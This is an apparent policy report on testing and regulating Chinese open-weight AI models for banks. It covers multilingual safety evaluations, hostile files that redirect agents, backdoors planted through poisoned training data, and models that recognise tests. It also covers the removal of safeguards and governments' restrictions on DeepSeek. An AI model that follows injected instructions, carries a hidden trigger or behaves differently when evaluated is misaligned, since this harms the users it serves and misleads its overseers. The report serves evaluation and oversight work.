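UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, as CAISI had. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights and its hosting limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 software flaws. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*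 (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this is weak evidence about whether the model could attack a well-guarded bank.

### Languages and agents

American evaluators work mostly in English, but a model's behaviour can depend on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Singapore's institute has led two joint exercises that address the shortage of testing in other languages.

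The multilingual exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages that included English, Malay, Mandarin and Cantonese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model judged the answers first, and people who spoke each language then checked them.

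On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. In Malay, the models sometimes switched to a similar language, or gave a warning and then part of the harmful answer.

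The AI judge often missed that last pattern because it treated the warning as a sign of a safe answer. Its ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in each of four languages, including Malay. A bank that uses a model to check thousands of Qwen's drafts should therefore have lawyers read a sample in every language.

Access also mattered in this exercise. Singapore ran the models on its own testing toolkit, while Kenya's institute checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the evaluation. Kenya could have downloaded any open-weight models and repeated the evaluation without that right, if it had the necessary computers.

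The other exercise tested agents in nine languages, none of them Malay. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only by letter: A was a larger closed model and B a smaller open-weight one. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger.

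Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. The best result in any language, 57%, was far below the best results of about 99% in the earlier exercise, where models only had to talk. The figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. With 156 tasks and a single run, small differences between languages aren't reliable. But the innocent request with a hostile file is close to what an agent at the loan bank would face whenever it opened a borrower's document.

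Seah and colleagues used two AI judges this time, and both were less reliable than the judge of the chat answers. The better one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. In one case, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

### How much a perfect score proves

If the loan bank generates 3,000 drafts from independently chosen loans and every draft has the early-repayment clause, the true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that no failures happened to occur in the sample.

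If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower it to one in a million, the bank would need three million tests without a failure.

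The calculation assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the software or the AI judge catches only half of the bad drafts, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The bank would learn little more from 3,000 copies of the same loan with different names than from a handful of loans.

The bound covers only inputs like those tested, and this is usually the greater weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight American model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, so the upper bound for prompts of that kind was about 4%. When the same prompts were given in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. A small AI model labelled the answers and may have made mistakes, especially outside English. Still,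 nobody could have predicted the results in the other languages from the English score, and more English tests would not have helped. The experiment took about two hours on a desktop computer, so a bank has little excuse for testing in only one language.

### Hidden defects

Some faults appear so rarely, or under such specific conditions, that ordinary tests will almost certainly miss them. If a phrase that triggers a fault appears in one loan file in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of 3,000 files will not contain it.

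A backdoor is a fault of this kind that someone has trained into a model on purpose. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to create one in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents worked on both, so a huge training set is no protection in itself. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and Qwen3-32B is larger than any of them, so the study doesn't show that someone could as easily make Qwen favour one borrower. The developer may also be a victim, since it may not know what is in all the text it collects, and this applies to American models as well as Chinese ones.

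A conditional fault can also arise unintentionally. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write computer code and added details irrelevant to the programming, including some on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as that the program was for a system in Tibet. The share of code with severe security flaws rose from about 19% without such details to about 27% in the worst case. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an unexpected effect of training the model to follow the party's line than the result of DeepSeek training it to sabotage anyone.

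An ordinary programming test would not mention Tibet, so it would show only the 19%. A bank can check for a suspected effect by repeating a test and changing only the irrelevant detail. This would work well for political terms, nationalities or company names that the bank has reason to worry about, but nobody can list every phrase that might matter. The finding also concerns an early version of R1 and doesn't establish that Qwen, which OCBC reportedly used for coding, has the same problem.

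In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees warned in a report that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They are right that this is possible. The possibility is a reason to test more cleverly and to limit what a model can do, but it is not evidence that a particular model has a hidden fault. A regulator that treated it as proof would have to reject every model whose training it could not inspect, including GPT and Claude.

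Models can also recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 almost always showed awareness that it was being evaluated. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. Some agents carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. A bank can reduce this problem by testing with realistic loan files instead of obvious puzzles.

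### From the base model to the bank's application

The model an institute tests is rarely identical to the one a bank uses. The bank may have trained its copy further on old loan agreements, which changes the weights. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless additional training could weaken a model's safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can also deliberately remove the safeguards of a downloaded model such as GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, so its results don't apply to them. A vendor's modified version of a model needs its own tests for the same reason.

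A new version of a model can perform very differently from the last. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 44.6% of the software repairs, while the original R1, released four months earlier, solved 25.4%. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that in December the British institute found that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on a new set of simulated networks. An official who still relied on the July result would badly underestimate the hacking ability of a model that anyone can now download.

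The way a bank runs a model can change its behaviour, even when the weights are identical. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommended. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the model, which needs less memory, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had done no serious harm. A bank that compresses Qwen to fit cheaper processors should similarly test the compressed model on loan agreements.

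Connecting the model to the bank's systems matters more than any of these settings. If a borrower's document contains a malicious instruction, a chatbot that follows it produces a bad paragraph, but an agent with access to email and the customer database might send the borrower's file to a criminal. Tests of the model alone can't measure this damage, because it depends on what the bank allows the agent to do.

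The bank therefore needs to test the whole application, including the instructions, document search, templates, filters, permissions and loan officers. The application may do better than the model alone if ordinary software inserts the compulsory clauses, or worse if, for example, the document search gives Qwen an outdated agreement to copy. The bank can also test its officers by slipping a few faulty drafts into a training exercise and counting how many they catch, which no institute could learn from the model's weights.

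A cloud company is unlikely to do this work for the bank. Just Security notes that Microsoft's documentation describes models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, as not "evaluated by Microsoft". Customers are left to assess the models' risk and safety themselves. MAS expects banks to do such testing in any case. But a good result would apply only to that bank's application. Another bank could download the same Qwen file, connect it to different systems and get a different result.

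## What happened when governments restricted DeepSeek?

DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data when South Korea's privacy regulator pressed it, but it gave Italy and Berlin much less of what they asked for. Other governments barred its products from their staff's devices. Hardly any of these measures covered the weights of DeepSeek's models, so private companies could generally keep running the models on their own computers or through a cloud provider.

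Most of the measures date from the weeks after R1's release in January 2025, when millions of people were downloading an app that stored their input in China. The concerns included data security as well as access by the Chinese government. Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database in January, containing over a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

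### Italy's order to the company

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. Two DeepSeek companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed the app from Italian app stores. They claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, did not apply to their activities.

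The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected that claim. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it. By 30 January the app was gone from the Italian stores, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. A website does not normally count as an offer to Italians just because they can open it, but DeepSeek had also put an app in the Italian stores and signed up users there, so the Garante had the better argument.

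The Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to explain how it processed data, had published its privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. It ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. If they disobeyed, they could face criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. But the Garante had no obvious way to collect a fine from companies based in China, and it did not order Italian internet providers to block the website.

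*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force after a year. The Garante had obtained much more from OpenAI in 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT. OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. The Garante applied the same law both times, but OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy, while DeepSeek said it had never meant to operate there.

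Greece's privacy regulator succeeded with a narrower demand. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and a week later the company reported that it had hired a firm in Vienna. This gave European regulators and users a contact in the EU, but it required little of DeepSeek and left its servers in China.

### South Korea's terms

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the service launched there. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account, and it suspended new downloads from 15 February on the Commission's recommendation. *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the apps disappeared from the local Apple and Google stores. BusinessWorld noted that the website remained accessible, and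 people who already had the app could keep using it.

In April the Commission published its findings under the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent or disclosure. The data included the full text of prompts, which DeepSeek sent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said the transfers helped with security and the design of the service. The Commission considered it unnecessary to send the prompts, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April. During the inspection DeepSeek also added an age check, a privacy policy in Korean and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training.

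The Commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explained that if the company accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official correction order, and it would have to report on how it had carried them out. A Commission official said that DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume downloads, and it resumed them on 28 April, ten weeks after the suspension.

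Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the company's acceptance as partial. The Commission planned to inspect its compliance at least twice a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* reports that in November 2025 the Commission cited the case in a competition for good public administration. This suggests that the Commission was pleased with the result, but does not show that DeepSeek had kept every promise.

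Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated because the Commission was known for tough enforcement, such as ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and because the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek. Both explanations are plausible, but the Korean terms were also easier to meet. They required disclosure and a legal basis for sending data abroad, but did not require DeepSeek to stop storing data in China. As Christakis notes, DeepSeek still told users worldwide in its December 2025 privacy policy that it collected and stored their data there. The settlement therefore did little for anyone worried mainly about access by the Chinese government.

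### Berlin's appeal to Apple and Google

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) objected to DeepSeek's transfer of personal data to China. The EU has not recognised China's data protections as adequate, so Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires companies that transfer personal data there to provide their own safeguards. On 6 May 2025 the Commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet this requirement, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from the German app stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

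Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the regulator decided against a fine because it could not enforce one in China. Instead, on 27 June, it notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone send a platform such a notice. The platform must review the notice and decide on it, but does not have to agree.

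Both companies refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. At the end of 2025 the regulator planned to complain to the companies about their refusal, and if that failed, it could take the matter to a dispute settlement body. The app was still in the German stores in January 2026.

Apple and Google had reason to hesitate. Christakis argues that the rules on transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does, and he cites guidance from the EU's own privacy regulators. Berlin may have an answer to this, because its notice concerned data that DeepSeek passed on to other Chinese companies. But app stores are poorly suited to settling the dispute. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warned that such notices could turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated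 privacy disputes and leave an app illegal in one EU country but lawful in another.

Even a successful notice would have stopped only new installations from the two stores. As in South Korea, users could have kept using the website and the apps they already had.

### Bans on government devices

A government can bar its own staff from installing DeepSeek without the company's cooperation. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs did so on 31 January 2025, citing the risk that information would leak across the border. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*, the order is in force and covers government agencies and critical infrastructure. Governments often count large banks as critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether this order binds any private bank.

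Australia followed on 4 February. The secretary of its Home Affairs department, who can issue binding security directions to federal agencies, ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products and block access to them. The grounds, quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, were the amount of data DeepSeek collected and its exposure to orders from a foreign government. The direction was still on the department's published list in August 2026, alongside a broader one from October 2025 that set a common standard for risky technology.

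In the United States, many states restricted DeepSeek through governors' orders, agency memos or legislation. Virginia's governor banned the app from state devices and networks on 11 February 2025, citing research that it contained code able to send login details to China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecoms company. In a memo a day later, Oregon objected that DeepSeek collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek later told the Korean inspectors that it had written this part of its privacy policy before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. Oregon could hardly have known this, and reasonably relied on the company's policy. Christakis and Raj, who describe these state measures, report no repeals as of January 2026. A bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices had not passed by then.

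Some of these bans also affect private companies. Montana's attorney general, Knudsen (2025), wrote that any third party wishing to do business with the state's justice department "also may not use DeepSeek". Read literally, this would require a bank that holds the department's accounts to stop using DeepSeek for all its work. In Australia, Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* describes optional contract terms under which a government supplier must keep banned AI out of what it delivers and check its own suppliers. Telstra and Optus in Australia and Toyota in Japan had no legal duty to restrict DeepSeek, but all three barred it from work devices or from use by employees.

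### What the measures left available

The table sorts the main measures by what they reached.

| Measure | What it reached | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | The company, and its use of data from people in Italy | The weights, including copies hosted by others |
| South Korea's suspension and terms | New downloads for ten weeks, then the company's data practices | The website and installed apps throughout, and the weights |
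| Berlin's notices | The app stores, which refused to act | The app, the website and the weights |
| Taiwan's order | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Use by other companies and the public |
| Australia's direction | Federal agencies' systems and devices | Private use, and local copies of the weights in some states' agencies |
| US state bans | State employees, devices and networks, and some contractors | Most private use |

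Microsoft added R1 to its cloud platform on 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order. It also barred its own employees from using DeepSeek's service, distinguishing the model from the service much as OCBC did in Singapore. If the loan bank were in Milan and drafted its agreements with R1 on Microsoft's servers or its own, the Garante's order would not apply, because DeepSeek would receive none of the borrowers' data. The bank would still have duties under the GDPR.

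Some governments deliberately did not extend their restrictions to the model weights. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source language models that an agency runs on its own systems with suitable precautions. The exemption requires that "the entire codebase is available for inspection". R1 may not meet this condition, because DeepSeek published its weights without everything used to train it. South Australia made a similar exemption. In India, the finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices, while the technology minister said that India could host DeepSeek's model on its own servers after security checks.

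The US Department of Energy had stricter requirements. In August 2025 the University of Idaho applied them by banning DeepSeek's models, including "downloadable 'open weights' AI models", from all devices the department owned. This is the clearest case of a restriction that covered the weights, but it applied only to one owner's devices. It would also be hard to enforce on a computer with no internet connection, particularly if somebody had renamed the file or used a derivative of the model.

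### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions changed DeepSeek's conduct in South Korea and, to a lesser degree, in Europe, where it appointed a representative and rewrote its privacy policy. Device bans probably reduced exposure as well. Pentagon staff had used the chatbot for about two days before the military blocked it on its unclassified network, a measure that did not require DeepSeek's cooperation. But no government seems to have published figures on how much its employees' use fell, and a device ban does not stop an employee from entering a work document into the chatbot on a personal phone.

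Figures for worldwide use are a poor measure of the orders' effect. Christakis and Raj conclude that the restrictions had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's global growth, citing a 960% rise in downloads of its models from Hugging Face in the nine months after R1's release. But those downloads are of weights, which the orders mostly did not restrict. They also cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek's share of use was low in North America and Europe but 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. The restrictions may have contributed to this difference, but so did limited access to American chatbots in the countries where DeepSeek's share was highest.

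Nearly all the orders left out the model itself. That was reasonable where the only worry was data reaching China, but the orders did nothing about the weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's weights.

A ban on the app could create a new risk if it pushed people towards copies of the model from unknown sources. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights on Hugging Face, but found altered versions that could run harmful code when loaded. A bank that downloads a model should therefore get it from the developer's page and check the file.

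Restrictions that named only DeepSeek also left out its competitors. In its direction to Western Australia's agencies, WA Government (2025) explicitly said that its position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products. A state official who lost access to DeepSeek could still use another Chinese chatbot with similar data practices, subject only to the state's general rules on AI.

Christakis and Raj describe no order from a financial regulator telling banks or insurers to stop using a Chinese model. The closest is *CFO Directive 2025-01* (Patronis, 2025), issued by Florida's chief financial officer, whose department oversees parts of the insurance business. It banned DeepSeek from the department's own devices from 19 February 2025, but did not cover the firms the department oversees. A formal warning from the Czech cybersecurity agency reached a little further into private business, obliging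 operators of critical information infrastructure to assess the risk of DeepSeek's products and take countermeasures. A financial regulator may have restricted a Chinese model without announcing it, since supervisors often give banks instructions in confidence.

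## How do other legal systems gain power over AI suppliers abroad?

Governments gain power over foreign AI suppliers mainly by regulating something that happens on their own territory. The European Union imposes duties on companies that release models on its market. Financial authorities in the EU and Britain supervise technology companies that many banks depend on. South Korea requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, and the United States can forbid transactions with suppliers tied to countries it has named as adversaries. Most of these laws work much better against a company that sells a service than against one that has given away a model's weights.

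| Law | Trigger | Strongest power | Largest penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforcement began in August 2026; no known fine |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Important financial firms depend on a supplier they can't easily replace | Inspect the supplier; have banks stop using it | 1% of average daily turnover, for each day of refusal, for up to six months | 19 suppliers listed |
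| UK critical third-party regime | A supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | Give the supplier directions; bar it from serving financial firms | No fines | Four suppliers designated |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A foreign AI company passes a size threshold | Suspend an unsafe service | 30 million won (about US$21,000) | In force, with fines deferred for at least a year |
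| US supply-chain rules | A named foreign adversary has authority over the supplier, and the transaction is too risky | Prohibit supply, installation or use | Civil fines, and prison for wilful breaches | Kaspersky's software and Chinese and Russian car technology; no AI model |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers AI applications and general-purpose models, such as Qwen or GPT, which can do many different tasks. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Supplying a model for free counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and the Act's preamble mentions direct downloads as a way to place a model on the market. Alibaba therefore probably placed Qwen3 on the EU market by publishing the weights, although it could argue that offering a file to the whole world is not the same as offering it to Europeans.

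A developer outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company in the EU that deals with regulators on the developer's behalf. It checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office can therefore get the documentation without going to the developer abroad. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the office why. The representative need not hold any of the developer's money, so a fine may be no easier to collect.

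Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office has been able to use its formal powers over models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents from developers. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it. For the evaluation, it may use outside experts and ask for source code. It can then require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model or take it off the market. A developer that refuses access can be fined for the refusal alone.

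The office's trouble with Anthropic's Mythos shows that this legal right does not guarantee access. The right also depends on the model reaching the EU market. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe has few duties under these provisions, even if criminals could use that model against European banks.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already held with developers during the year before its formal powers took effect, and it may use those powers if the dialogues fail. It does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market in its first four months with these powers, but that is too short to show whether developers outside Europe would obey.

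#### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the main duties for high-risk applications to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. High-risk applications include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. If the loan bank were in Frankfurt and used Qwen to decide who gets a loan, these duties would apply to it from December 2027. They probably would not apply if Qwen only drafted the agreement after an officer had approved the loan.

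The amendment did not delay the duties for models or the AI Office's power to enforce them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms. But developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, Wilson Sonsini notes. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to the model in the loan bank's example.

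The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by another company in the same group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office would supervise a chatbot that Alibaba built on its own Qwen model, while national authorities would normally supervise an application that a bank or software vendor built on Qwen.

#### Open-weight models under the Act

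The Act exempts many open-weight models from the duties to provide technical documentation and appoint a representative. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

A model loses the exemption if it poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text. For Qwen3-32B, this gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, so Alibaba would probably not need a representative for this model. A model of this type trained on the same amount of text would cross the threshold at about 46 billion parameters.

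The exemption makes sense for some purposes, because anyone can test published weights without the developer's help. But the weights do not show why a model drops a clause, and the developer's documentation might. A representative would also be most useful to regulators when a model has no supplier in Europe, and the exemption removes the requirement to have one in many of those cases.

Companies that alter a model usually do not take on the duties of a model provider. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model generally takes on those duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original computation. AI Singapore's further training of Qwen used about 0.3% as much text as the original training, so it would fall far below this threshold. But if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that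 builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider.

### Suppliers that many banks depend on

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It mostly regulates how financial firms manage their own technology, but it also puts some of their suppliers under direct oversight. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly choose these suppliers. Each supplier is then assigned one of the three as its Lead Overseer.

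Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists DORA's four criteria for designation: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that the authorities began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts.

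The first list, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 suppliers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services among them. The list did not include Alibaba or any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM train their own models, but the authorities listed them as providers of cloud computing and other technology services.

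A Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate a supplier and inspect its premises. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's government does not object, which is consistent with the limit on enforcement abroad in the *Lotus* case. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The penalty can run for no more than six months, so the total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

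The Lead Overseer issues recommendations, which a supplier may decline to follow if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. This is the more serious threat for most suppliers, and EU regulators can carry it out without enforcing anything abroad.

DORA uses the same leverage to bring suppliers into the EU. If the authorities designate a supplier based outside the EU, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Regulators can then inspect and penalise the subsidiary, though the supplier does not have to store data in Europe. The rule has probably had little effect so far, because the large cloud companies already had European subsidiaries. It would matter more if European banks came to depend on an AI developer with no office in the EU.

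If the Frankfurt bank used Qwen through Microsoft's cloud, the Lead Overseer could question Microsoft about the service. But like MAS, it could not use that power to get Alibaba's training records.

#### The British version

Britain's critical third-party regime has a similar purpose, but the Treasury chooses the suppliers. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier as critical if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how many firms use the services and how important they are to those firms' essential work.

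The UK Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives 13 July as the start of supervision, which the authority shares with the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority. The regime's rules had been in force since January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that they bind only designated companies, so they applied to no company for the first 18 months.

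Tech Monitor reports that the four companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators can also give them binding directions, which a Lead Overseer under DORA cannot do. They can publicly censure a supplier or bar it from serving financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

Britain does not require a local subsidiary. It designated one company each from Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle's is British, Google's and Microsoft's are Irish, and Amazon's is registered in Luxembourg. If one of them refused to obey, the regulators could still act against British banks' use of its services.

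A ban on one of these companies would also hurt the banks. A regulator can't credibly threaten to cut most of the country's banks off from Amazon within a week, because the regime exists to prevent that kind of disruption. The threat is more credible against a supplier that banks could replace, but such a supplier is less likely to meet the criteria.

Neither regime is likely to deal with bad drafting unless it threatens the financial system. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) predicts further designations, and an AI developer could be included if enough banks built essential services on its hosted model. A developer with a few small customers would not be designated, however poor its model was.

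### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in the country. A company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several thresholds. The International Trade Administration, an American agency that advises exporters, lists three: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, and an average of one million daily users in Korea. A company may also need a representative if the government has fined it for ignoring an order.

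The science ministry's plans for the Act in September 2025 would have required OpenAI and Google to appoint local representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. A representative answers the government's questions and is responsible for safety reports, so officials don't have to find the right office abroad and persuade it to reply.

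Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. A company that fails to appoint a representative, refuses an inspection or disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, but the ministry has promised at least a year without fines. For high-impact AI, which includes loan screening, Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) adds that a company can be fined only after it ignores a corrective order.

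The fine is too small to influence OpenAI or Google. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the Act "largely an empty shell" and argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest foreign companies. This is harsh, because a suspension could cost a popular service far more than 30 million won, and even a weakly enforced duty gives officials someone to talk to. But the article is right to look outside the Act for stronger powers, since Korea used its privacy law to obtain changes from DeepSeek in 2025.

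The thresholds are also a poor measure of how much a model matters. Alibaba's shopping business alone takes it past the threshold for total revenue. A small laboratory that gave away an excellent model could stay below every threshold, even if hundreds of Korean companies ran it on their own computers.

### American supply-chain rules

American rules based on a 2019 executive order on information and communications technology let the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on a transaction because of who made the technology, even if the supplier has sold nothing defective. The maker must be under the ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, and the department must find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning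 Certain Software Products and Services* lists the adversaries as China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela.

Any company headquartered in China automatically meets the first condition, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta and Mistral do not, though their models are also foreign to a bank in Singapore.

#### The Kaspersky precedent

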